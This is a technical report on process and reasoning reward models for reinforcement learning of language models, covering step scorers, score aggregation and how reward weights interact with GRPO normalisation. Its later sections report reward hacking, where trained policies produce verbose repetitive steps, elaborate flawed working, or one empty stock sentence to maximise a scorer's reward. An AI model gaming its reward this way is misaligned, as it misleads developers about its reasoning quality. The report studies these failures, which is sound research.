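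The wrong answers were essential. Lee and colleagues measured how often a correct step outscored an incorrect one, a test on which guessing gives 0.5. Using both terms gave 0.765, while using only the term for the right answer gave 0.419, which is worse than chance. The completion-based scorer got 0.759 on the same test, so by this measure the new labels were only slightly better, though they took fewer resources to produce.

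This design depends on the answer even more directly than completions do, because the right answer appears in the formula. Simply asserting that "the answer is 150" would greatly raise the probability of 150 and could get a very high label, as could the remark about the number pencilled beside the timetable. A careful check of a result to which the model already assigns high probability would get a label near zero. The label measures how informative a step is about the answer, which is often correlated with validity but is a different property. Lee and colleagues used their scorer only to choose among finished solutions and did not train a policy with it.

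### Turning step scores into one score

Ranking whole solutions requires a way to combine the step scores. Common choices are the mean, the minimum, the product and the score of the last step. Imagine four solutions to the same five-step problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.33 | 0.80 |
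| Q | 0.90, 0.70, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.70 | **0.46** | 0.90 |
| R | 0.98, 0.98, 0.45, 0.98, 0.96 | **0.87** | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| S | 0.60, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.12 | **0.99** |

Each rule ranks a different solution first. R has one very doubtful step in an otherwise clean argument, so it ranks first by the mean and last by the minimum. S is shaky almost throughout but ends with a number the scorer rates highly, so it ranks first if only the last step counts.

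Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) likewise multiplies the probabilities that each step contains no error. This interpretation makes sense when the scores measure correctness, but not when they measure the chance of success, because each score then already accounts for the rest of the solution. For example, a five-step solution with a 50% chance of success at every step would get a product of about 0.03.

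Solution length also affects the score. Adding five trivial steps to R, each scored 0.99, would raise the mean from 0.87 to 0.93, leave the minimum at 0.45, and lower the product from 0.41 to 0.39. The mean, which Lee and colleagues used, therefore rewards padding, while the product favours short solutions. The last-step score depends least on the number of steps but is also the most likely to reflect only the answer.

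### One score for the whole text

A thinking reward model gives a single score to the whole reasoning text, so it doesn't have to combine scores for individual steps. Fan and colleagues built one for *SophiaVL-R1* because they thought step scorers were too rigid and too easy to exploit with repeated or meaningless steps.

They began with 470,331 responses that a 7-billion-parameter model had produced during GRPO training, so the texts contained the kinds of mistakes that policies make in practice. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family scored each one from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using five criteria:

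- whether each step follows from the previous one
- whether the methods and facts are correct
- whether there are logical flaws or unsupported assumptions
- whether the text stays in one language
- whether it avoids repetition and irrelevant steps

The scores were unevenly distributed, so a model trained on them might have learned to favour the most common values. Fan and colleagues filtered out noisy examples and sampled the rest to get between 5,000 and 15,000 in each tenth of the scale. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the resulting 156,703 examples to write the score directly. A model this small takes little enough compute to run on every response.

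VLRewardBench tests reward models that handle images by having them pick the better of two responses, so guessing would get about half right. The scorer got 48.6% right, up from 43.1% before training, while an older 72-billion-parameter Qwen model got 39.5%. Most of the improvement came from questions about general quality and invented details. On the reasoning questions, the scorer rose from 51.5% to 54.4%, while the older Qwen model and GPT-4o mini both got about 58%. These results are only weak evidence that the scorer can judge reasoning, although the test compares whole responses and may not suit a model trained to score only their reasoning.

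Individual scores could be far off. One solution to a geometry problem contradicted itself about an angle before reaching the right answer, and scored 0.7. On an open-ended question, a response that identified eight relevant points scored 0.0, while another that identified six scored 0.8. Pan and colleagues note that reward models' scores can change substantially after slight changes in wording.

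A 72-billion-parameter model produced the labels without an answer key, under instructions to judge the reasoning rather than the answer. But it saw the whole response, including the answer. Whenever it could solve the problem itself, a wrong answer could easily have lowered the score, or a right answer could have raised the score of poor reasoning. The resulting scorer therefore predicts answers less than one trained on completions does, but nobody has measured by how much. Two of the five criteria also have little to do with validity, so a valid but repetitive text could get the same score as a concise one with a small error.

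### Learning from improved and damaged reasoning

Language models are not very consistent when they assign scores such as 0.6 or 0.7. Judging which of two texts is better may be easier, especially if someone has deliberately made one worse. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such comparisons to build a scorer for programming problems.

A 32-billion-parameter model first wrote reasoning for each problem. It then produced an improved version, for example by filling a logical gap or removing a redundant step, and a damaged version. The instructions for the damaged version included misstating a constraint, adding an irrelevant detour, stopping early and deleting a key step. The flaws had to be as subtle as a plausible human error. Each problem yielded three pairs: improved against damaged, improved against original, and original against damaged.

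The scorer learned from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard method for turning comparisons into scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, t^{a}) - s(x, t^{b})\big)$$

Here *x* is the problem, *tᵃ* is the better reasoning, *tᵇ* is the worse one, *s* is the score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the better text scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the right preference and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every text about one problem would leave it unchanged. A score therefore shows how a text compares with others on the same problem but gives little information about its absolute quality.

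To test the scorer, the team built a benchmark called LCB-RB from naturally occurring reasoning. They sampled 50 solutions to each programming problem. GPT-4o checked whether the reasoning was sound and whether the code followed it, and two of the researchers reviewed the remaining solutions. They found enough sound reasoning with reliably matching code but little clearly flawed reasoning with matching code, and ended up with 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter scorer gave the sound reasoning the higher score in 62.6% of the pairs.

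| Scorer | Accuracy on LCB-RB |
|---|---|
| 7B model before training | 53.8% |
| 7B model trained on numerical scores | 57.7% |
| 7B model trained on pairs | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.9% |

The second row is the closest thing to a direct comparison with *SophiaVL-R1* because it uses the same kind of labels. Pairs did better, but with only 219 examples, the margin of error on 62.6% is more than six points either way, so the five-point difference could be partly luck. The scorer also got more than a third of the pairs wrong. It got 99.8% right on the mathematics part of RewardBench, which compares finished solutions. This suggests that telling good solutions from bad ones can be far easier than telling good reasoning from bad.

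The model that wrote the training pairs also wrote the solutions in LCB-RB. When Fan and colleagues replaced half the training pairs with pairs from a different model, accuracy on LCB-RB fell from 62.6% to 55.3%. They think the mixture diluted the signal, but the original scorer may also have partly learned the style of the model that wrote both sets. Accuracy also fell on RewardBench, which supports their explanation, but the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

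The team built the training pairs without an answer key or program tests. The label records which text had errors inserted, so this scorer is less likely than most to become an answer predictor. However, the inserted errors may differ from the ones a policy makes by itself. The team also did not first check that the original reasoning was correct, so an "improved" text could be a clearer version of a bad plan.

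Good scores on such a scale might not predict working code. In a preliminary study, GPT-4o mini classified the reasoning behind 33,146 solutions whose code followed the stated plan. The programs passed their tests 27% of the time when the reasoning was judged flawless and 23% of the time when it was judged flawed. With so many solutions, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Either the flaws GPT-4o mini flagged often didn't affect the program, or most failures had causes it couldn't detect.

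### Rubrics, proofs and a check on the grader

Some developers give a large model a rubric instead of training a small scorer, as *DRACO* does for each step of a long coding task. This requires no training labels, but whether the grader acts as an answer check depends on what it is given to read. If the input includes a reference answer, the grader may score by matching answers. This is much less likely with proofs, which usually have no separate answer to match.

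*DeepSeekMath-V2* used a three-level rubric for proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a severe gap gets 0. A proof may not rely on a published result unless it also proves that result. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. It then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, which writes a list of problems with the proof and ends with a score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the verifier earns

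$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward lets DeepSeek's verifier earn full marks for a correct score even when its criticisms are wrong. Suppose a proof is wrong because it divides by zero in line 4, and the expert gave it 0. The verifier can also give it 0 but cite a nonexistent mistake in line 9, and still earn the full reward. This is the same problem as a correct answer with flawed reasoning, since the verifier's score is its answer and its criticisms are its reasoning.

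DeepSeek's solution was another grader, which it calls a meta-verifier. Mathematicians scored the verifier's criticisms for whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score, and a second model learned to predict these ratings. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where the first factor checks that the output follows the required layout. Because the factors multiply, a correct score supported by invented criticisms now earns little or nothing. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself supplied those quality ratings, however, and the verifier had trained to please it. Ratings from mathematicians who had no part in the training would be better evidence.

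The meta-verifier only checks criticisms the verifier makes, so it can detect an invented error but not a real one the verifier missed. DeepSeek runs the verifier many times to catch errors that a single run might miss. If each run has a 30% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one of eight independent runs catches it is 94%. The real figure would be lower because runs of the same model tend to miss the same errors.

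This combination eventually replaced the human labellers. For each new proof, the verifier generated several analyses, and several runs of the meta-verifier voted on each analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no legitimate fault was found, it received 1. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. It labelled all the data for its last two rounds of training automatically, and reports that checks showed good agreement with experts, but gives no figures.

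The company then trained the proof-writing model on the verifier's scores. The model also had to grade its own proof, because the company had noticed that models asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the honesty and accuracy of the self-assessment made up the other 24%.

The finished proofs are the best outside evidence that the verifier does not often accept bad proofs. Using a large amount of computing, the system refined its proofs until one passed all 64 verification attempts or it ran out of rounds. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proofs and judged five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fully solved. On the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the proofs earned 118 out of 120 points.

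Because the labels rate whole arguments, this verifier resembles an answer predictor about as little as any learned scorer in this report. Some of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these, a wrong answer would lower the score, but a correct answer cannot earn full marks without a valid argument.

### Counting "therefore"

A scorer can also work without a model. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) tried a "thinking quality" reward while training models on multiple-choice medical questions. It gave 50% of the marks to any reasoning longer than 20 characters. Another 30% depended on the number of words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally", and the last 20% on numbered lists. The reward also penalized repetitive text.

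On the train question, this rule would give about half marks to "14:00 to 16:30 is 2 hours 30 minutes, which is 150 minutes" and much more to "1. First, trains are fast. 2. Then they arrive. Therefore, finally, the answer is 230." The rule doesn't depend on the answer, so it can't be an answer predictor, and it doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is valid either.

Kansal and Jha report that the reward made outputs more readable at first but was often unstable and led to reward hacking, with the model producing useless chains of reasoning. They also combined it with three other rewards: one for a right answer, one for similarity to a stronger model's reasoning, and one for mentioning the medical concepts that connect the question to its answer. With this combination, accuracy fell to 55.21%, from the 70.86% that supervised training alone had achieved.

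That collapse is hard to attribute to "therefore" alone, because no run tested the thinking-quality reward separately. The rewards for right answers and for medical concepts also did badly together, at 68.03%, although each worked well by itself. When Kansal and Jha used all four rewards on a model without prior supervised training, accuracy rose slightly. The training set-up may have made the collapse worse, because the policy generated only two responses per question. In a group of two, GRPO's normalisation turns any difference in reward, however small, into advantages of +1 and −1. If both answers were right, one extra "therefore" could have determined which response the training reinforced.

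The most successful combination kept the reward for medical concepts and penalised wrong answers more heavily, reaching 82.20%. The concept reward is also a surface rule, since it only checks whether certain words appear, but those words come from a chain of facts linking the question to the right answer. A model that uses them is more likely to be reasoning about the right things and to have found the answer, so this reward, too, partly predicts whether the answer is correct.

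## Adding a reasoning reward to an answer reward

The simplest way to train on both rewards is to add them, with a weight on the reasoning reward:

$$R_i = y_i + k\,q_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer reward of response $i$, $q_i$ is its reasoning reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and $k$ is the weight. With $k = 0.3$, a right answer whose reasoning scores 0.9 earns 1.27, and a wrong answer with equally good reasoning earns 0.27. A developer who doesn't fully trust the scorer would naturally choose a small $k$. This limits the scorer's influence in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, GRPO's normalisation cancels $k$.

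### What a small weight guarantees

Suppose the answer reward is 0 or 1 and the reasoning reward ranges from 0 to $k$. A right response earns at least 1 in total and a wrong one earns at most $k$, so any $k$ below 1 keeps every right response above every wrong one. GRPO's normalisation preserves this order.

The guarantee covers only the order of the responses. Whether training reinforces a response depends on the group's mean reward. For example, with $k = 0.3$, a group of eight might contain six right responses that have perfect reasoning scores and earn 1.3, a seventh right response that scores 0 for reasoning and earns 1, and a wrong response that earns 0. The mean is 1.1, so the seventh response has an advantage of −0.23 and training makes it less likely, despite its right answer. This is the intended effect if its reasoning is flawed, and a mistake if the scorer misjudged a valid but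 unusual argument.

The opposite can happen when right answers are rare. Suppose one right response scores 0 for reasoning, one wrong response scores 1, and six other wrong responses score 0. The mean reward is 0.16, and the wrong response that scored 1 earns 0.3, so it gets an advantage of +0.41.

A right response is certain to have a positive advantage only if the group contains more than $k(G-1)$ wrong ones, where $G$ is the group's size. With $G = 8$, this requires at least three wrong responses when $k = 0.3$, but only one when $k = 0.03$. Likewise, a wrong response is certain to have a negative advantage only if the group contains more than $k(G-1)$ right ones. In groups with both right and wrong responses, a smaller weight $k$ therefore provides more protection against advantages with the wrong sign.

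The protection is weaker when answers can earn partial credit. In the programming experiments in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the answer reward is the share of tests that a program passes. Suppose there are ten tests and $k = 0.3$. A program that passes all ten, with reasoning scored 0.1, gets a total reward of 1.03. A program that fails two, with reasoning scored 0.9, gets a higher reward of 1.07. To prevent this, $k$ must be smaller than the smallest gap between two possible answer rewards, which is 0.1 with ten tests and 0.01 with a hundred.

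Such reversals can become common in training. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, trained models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing, with extra rewards for short responses and, on writing, for a general quality score. The main grade for writing came from a judge model using a list of criteria. By the end of training, more than half of the variation in the extra writing rewards, measured by squared normalised scores, ranked responses in the opposite order to the main grade. The share stayed small on programming. These extra rewards didn't score reasoning, but they were added to the main grade in much the same way as a reasoning reward.

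### Why the weight cancels in uniform groups

If every response in a group has the same answer reward $y$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(y + kq_i) - (y + k\bar q)}{\operatorname{std}(y + kq_1, \dots, y + kq_G)} = \frac{k\,(q_i - \bar q)}{k\,s_q} = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{s_q}$$

where $\bar q$ and $s_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reasoning rewards. Subtracting the mean removes the answer reward, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the weight.

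Each group below has four responses, with reasoning scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. In the mixed group, the first two responses have right answers and the other two have wrong ones. In the uniform group, all four answers are right.

| Group | *k* | Score 0.9 | Score 0.3 | Score 0.1 | Score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.3 | +1.15 | +0.83 | −1.10 | −0.88 |
| Mixed | 0.03 | +1.02 | +0.98 | −1.01 | −0.99 |
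| Uniform | 0.3 | +1.52 | −0.51 | −1.18 | +0.17 |
| Uniform | 0.03 | +1.52 | −0.51 | −1.18 | +0.17 |

In the mixed group, cutting $k$ from 0.3 to 0.03 shrinks the gap between the first two responses from 0.33 to 0.04. In the uniform group, the gap stays at 2.03. The bottom two rows would be the same if all four answers were wrong. Training would then reinforce a wrong answer, because the response with the best-scored reasoning would still get +1.52. That is more than a right answer gets from the answer reward alone in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

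Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same result for a real implementation, which adds a constant of one millionth to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the example above, this constant would make little difference until $k$ fell to a few millionths. The reasoning reward has no effect at $k = 0$ but already has its full effect at $k = 0.001$. Gradually reducing $k$ during training would therefore barely weaken the reasoning reward in uniform groups until the very end.

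The size of the differences between scores is also lost. In an example from Leng and colleagues, seven of eight right responses have the same secondary score and the eighth scores slightly lower. The eighth gets −2.47 whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.5. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, with both rewards at full weight, a wrong answer gets only −1.87. A difference of 0.01 in a learned score, which is probably noise, can therefore bring a larger penalty than a wrong answer.

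It can make sense to let the reasoning reward act in these groups, since the answer reward contributes nothing there. When all the answers are right, only a reasoning reward can favour a sound solution over one that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. But the ordering guarantee only covers comparisons between right and wrong responses, so when the answers are all right or all wrong, the ranking depends entirely on the reasoning scorer.

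Gwak and Ritter's experiments give some idea of how much the scores themselves contribute. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems without an answer key, treating the most common answer in each group of responses as right. Responses that gave this answer received a bonus or penalty based on statistics of the model's uncertainty. This adjustment was at most 0.05, compared with a gap of 2 between agreeing and disagreeing responses. But when all the responses in a group agreed, the adjustment determined the whole advantage.

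Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% without the adjustment, 26.0% with random scores, and 27.6% with the paper's preferred score. The 95% confidence interval for the preferred score's lead over random scores just included zero. With a different set of training problems, random scores did better than the preferred score on two of six benchmarks. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the content of the scores and how much came from adding variation to groups that would otherwise produce no update.

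### How common uniform groups are

If each response is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group is uniform is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term covers groups whose answers are all right and the second covers groups whose answers are all wrong.

| Chance of a right answer | *G* = 4 | *G* = 8 | *G* = 16 | *G* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
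| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Larger groups help a great deal unless the question is extremely hard or easy. A policy's average accuracy can be misleading. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time on half the questions and 99% of the time on the rest has an average accuracy of 50%, but 92% of its groups of eight are all correct or all incorrect.

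Agrawal and colleagues counted the questions on which none of the sampled responses was right, before training and after one pass through the data:

| Training set | 1.5B model, before | 7B model, before | 1.5B model, after | 7B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.6% | 41.7% | 39.9% | 39.3% |
| DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 79.2% | 78.2% | 77.5% |

These figures exclude groups in which every answer was right, so the total share of uniform groups must be higher. Some of the failures may have been due to the length limit rather than the mathematics, because the 1.5B model could write at most 512 tokens per response during training, which is often too short for a competition problem. Even so, on a training set like DAPO-MATH, a reasoning reward with a nominal weight of 0.03 would act at full strength on around four questions in five.

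As the policy improves, it also produces more uniform groups in which every answer is correct. In the last 20 steps of one of Leng and colleagues' runs, these made up 16% of the mathematics groups used for the update. Once a model reliably answers most of its training questions correctly, the reasoning reward may provide much of the remaining signal, even if the developer meant it to have little influence.

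### Keeping the weight in force

One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The advantage in a uniform group is then $k(q_i - \bar q)$, so the response that scored 0.9 in the example gets +0.135 with $k = 0.3$ and +0.0135 with $k = 0.03$. A right answer in an evenly split group gets about +0.5, so the two rewards stay in proportion.

This remedy has done poorly in experiments, though they don't test a small reasoning weight. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Without the division, the model never learned the format. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with a length reward but without the division scored more than six points lower on mathematics than a run with no length reward. But the length reward had a weight of 1, so it would have been influential with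 or without the division.

GDPO, the method after which Liu and colleagues named their paper, normalises each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards:

$$A_i = \frac{y_i - \bar y}{s_y} + k\,\frac{q_i - \bar q}{s_q}$$

The method then normalises the results across the whole batch of questions to keep the advantages on a stable scale. If all the answers in a group are the same, the answer-reward term is zero and the reasoning-reward term keeps its factor of $k$. Before the batch step, the response that scored 0.9 gets +0.46 with $k = 0.3$ and +0.05 with $k = 0.03$. The batch step divides every group's values by the same number, so the advantages in a uniform group stay small compared with those in a mixed one.

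GDPO was originally designed to solve a different problem. Suppose a group contains two responses, and each is scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better response earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages. GDPO doubles the advantages in the second case, so satisfying both criteria counts for more than satisfying one.

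On the tool-calling task, training with GDPO gave 32.8% average accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. In mathematics, where training also rewarded responses under 4,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% on AIME with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO. The model had scored 55.4% before training, so the length reward still reduced accuracy somewhat.

Separate normalisation also has a weakness, because it stretches the reasoning scores in every group to the same spread, including mixed groups in which they barely differ. This tightens the ordering condition. In an evenly split group, normalised answer rewards are 2 apart, while two normalised reasoning scores can be as much as $\sqrt{2G}$ apart. Right responses are certain to stay ahead of wrong ones only if $k$ is below $\sqrt{2/G}$, which is 0.5 for groups of eight and about 0.18 for groups of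 64. A weight of 0.3 that was safe under the plain sum is therefore unsafe in large groups.

Changing the weight may also have less effect than expected. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong responses on AIME hardly changed under either GRPO or GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. The cancellation in uniform groups could have contributed under GRPO, but it can't explain the result under GDPO, where the weight doesn't cancel.

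Leng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed the extra rewards from GDPO. Mathematics scores rose by more than seven points in all three of their models, while halving the rewards' weights raised scores far less. Removing the rewards also lowered writing scores by more than four points, and no single value of $k$ was best for both tasks. This is one reason researchers have tried weights that depend on how well the two rewards agree, and gates that switch the second reward on or off.

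### How much weight the scorer can bear

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested mixtures in a setting where a program could check every step exactly. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs that specify which quantities depend on which others. A program converted each solution back into a graph and compared its quantities, dependencies and values with the original. The reward was

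$$R = \alpha R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{process}}$$

where the process reward was the share of steps that matched. They trained models of 100 million parameters on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested them on problems with up to 20.

The best linear mixture weighted the answer reward 0.2 and the process reward 0.8. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, process rewards raised first-attempt accuracy by 4 to 5 points. A stricter rule, which rewarded a right answer only if every step was correct, improved the results further. In the plain sum's notation, the best linear mixture has $k = 0.8/0.2 = 4$, which violates the ordering condition by a wide margin. For example, a wrong answer with nine of ten steps correct earns 0.72, more than the 0.60 earned by a right answer with five of ten correct.

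That reversal does little harm here, because the first response has the better reasoning. The process reward is also hard to earn without solving the problem, because the last step produces the answer and a response that gets it wrong can't get full process marks. However, a test solution counted as correct only if all its steps were also correct, so the process reward directly trained the models for part of what the test measured. The result doesn't show that final answers alone improved by as much.

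A learned scorer is different because its score combines the quality of the reasoning with the scorer's errors:

$$q_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $v_i$ is the true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The weight multiplies both. If the errors were random, they would mostly average out over many groups. But if the scorer consistently overrates long or confident texts, the policy can raise $\varepsilon_i$ by writing more of them, and a larger $k$ makes this more profitable. With an exact check, $\varepsilon_i$ is zero and the only way to raise the score is to get more steps right. Zhang, Neubig and Yue accordingly recommend process rewards only where the supervision is of high quality. Their check also relied on knowing the correct graph, which nobody has for an ordinary mathematics problem, where a valid solution may take an unexpected route.

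In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade a larger model playing a reluctant person. The outcome reward depended mainly on whether that person accepted the proposal, accepted it conditionally, stayed undecided or refused. After each turn, they also asked the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal, in a copy of the conversation that they then discarded. The change in its answers served as the process reward, though it was an imperfect measure. This method rewards turns in a conversation rather than steps in an argument, but it raises the same problem of how to weight the process reward against the outcome reward.

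| Process weight | Acceptance at step 60 | Acceptance at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% | 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 30.0% |

A moderate weight on the process reward helped partly because it allowed training to use groups with identical outcomes. With the outcome reward alone, 21% of groups had identical outcomes and produced no update. In the run with a weight of 0.5, the process reward supplied a signal in 83% of such groups.

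The failure at a weight of 1 is more surprising, because the process reward alone could not have made a conditional acceptance outrank a full one. The process rewards for a whole conversation could total at most about 1, while full acceptance was worth 2 more than conditional acceptance. The process reward still did harm because it made up 27% of the size of the advantages, up from 16% at a weight of 0.5, and hardly distinguished full from conditional acceptance. The best model trained with a weight of 1 left the simulated person just as favourably disposed as the model trained with 0.5, but it got full acceptance in 30.0% of conversations instead of 52.5%.

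The two rewards were also associated with different behaviours. Spelling out who would do what and when was the behaviour most strongly associated with acceptance, but it had the worst association with the process reward. Asking open questions about the person's concerns had the best association with the process reward and no significant association with acceptance.

Each weight had only one training run, and each evaluation used 120 scenarios, so the exact optimum is uncertain. The drop from 52.5% to 25.0% is too large to dismiss as evaluation noise, although an unlucky run could explain part of it. Choosing the weight with the highest acceptance during training would have been a mistake, since acceptance peaked at 58% with a weight of 1 and 52% with a weight of 0.5. A developer has to compare weights on questions or scenarios outside the training set, using a measure that excludes the process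 reward.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried fixed mixtures, using a learned scorer for mathematics. They multiplied the answer reward by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and added it to every step's score. Larger multipliers did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. They take this as evidence against fixed mixtures, but the answer never counted for more than the reasoning score at any step ($k$ was always at least 1, in the notation of the plain sum). The experiment therefore does not show whether a learned scorer would have helped at a weight of 0.3 or 0.03.

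## How training exploits a reasoning reward

A scorer can work well for choosing among finished solutions and still be a bad training reward. Suppose it scores most texts sensibly but greatly overrates one odd phrasing, which appears in one response in 10,000. If the scorer is used to pick the best of eight solutions, the phrasing will turn up about once in 1,250 questions and cause at most one wrong pick each time. A small training run with 64 questions per step, eight responses per question and 500 steps produces 256,000 responses, and the phrasing would appear in about 26 of them even if training didn't make it more common. But when one response in a group contains the phrasing and the other seven score about the same as each other, GRPO gives that response an advantage of about +2.65. The policy then uses the phrasing more often, and so earns the reward more often.

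Training therefore, in effect, searches for the scorer's mistakes. It moves the policy towards kinds of text that were scarce in the scorer's training data. Superficial features dominate the score on such text, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Tests on ordinary solutions contain little of it.

### Elaborate nonsense and safe emptiness

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of open step scorers, first on edited solutions and then as training rewards. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success at each step, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

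For the first test, they used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench. Four kinds of edit kept the reasoning intact, and the other four damaged the reasoning or its connection to the question. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter version of each scorer.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
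| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style barely affected either scorer, and their sensitivity to logic was inconsistent. The row for different questions is hard to interpret because its averages contradict the paper's discussion, which describes Skywork as reliably penalising the mismatch and Qwen as mostly missing it. Skywork's weak reaction to unfounded assumptions may also look worse than it is. In the example given, the inserted sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation then continues as before. This flaw in the argument hardly changes the chance of a right answer, which is what Skywork estimates.

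Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 questions with GRPO, using a scorer's output as the only reward. With the small Skywork scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen scorer, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

A model this small could hardly solve AIME problems, so even a perfect scorer might not have raised its accuracy much. Worryingly, its reward scores rose anyway. With Skywork as the scorer, the policy learned to write elaborate but flawed working. With Qwen, it ended up giving the same response every time, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for the scorer to penalise.

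Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 questions, without changing the mathematics, to see how much of the Skywork gain came from wording. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's average from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had averaged 0.246, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording.

The remaining 57%, called the content component, isn't necessarily better reasoning. Rephrasing doesn't fix an invalid argument, and it probably preserves most of the text's structure, which the scorer may also have overrated. The drop of 0.169 after rephrasing is also far larger than the 0.02 drop for ordinary solutions. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the smaller one comes from the larger Skywork scorer, but a gap like this would be expected if training had produced a style that is rare in ordinary solutions.

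In separate adversarial tests, the smallest scorer was by far the easiest to fool. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current step scorers detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen scorer, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. The policy responded to this scorer by writing no steps, even though the scorer could apparently check many steps quite well.

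### Blending in the answer reward

Those runs had no answer reward, which would have made an empty response much less profitable. Ye and colleagues tested a milder arrangement. They averaged the Qwen scorer's step scores, multiplied the average by 0.8 and added it to the answer reward. The weight was low enough to keep every right response above every wrong one. Even so, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was lower than with the answer reward alone:

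| Policy | Before training | Answer reward only | Blended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% |

In the 7B run with the blended reward, entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, fell quickly towards zero while responses kept getting longer. Ye and colleagues report that the policy had learned to raise its average step score by writing verbose, repetitive steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 was almost the same as with the answer reward alone, at 81.7% against 81.6%. It fell mainly on two competition benchmarks, AIME 2024 (15.2% against 20.6%) and AMC 2023 (58.0% against 64.4%). Truncation could explain part of the drop, since responses were limited to 4,096 tokens and hard problems need more of them for the solution itself.

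The low weight probably gave so little protection because it cancels in uniform groups. Such groups are common when there are only four responses per question, as in these runs. Falling entropy would make them even more common, because a policy that writes nearly the same response every time usually gives the same answer too.

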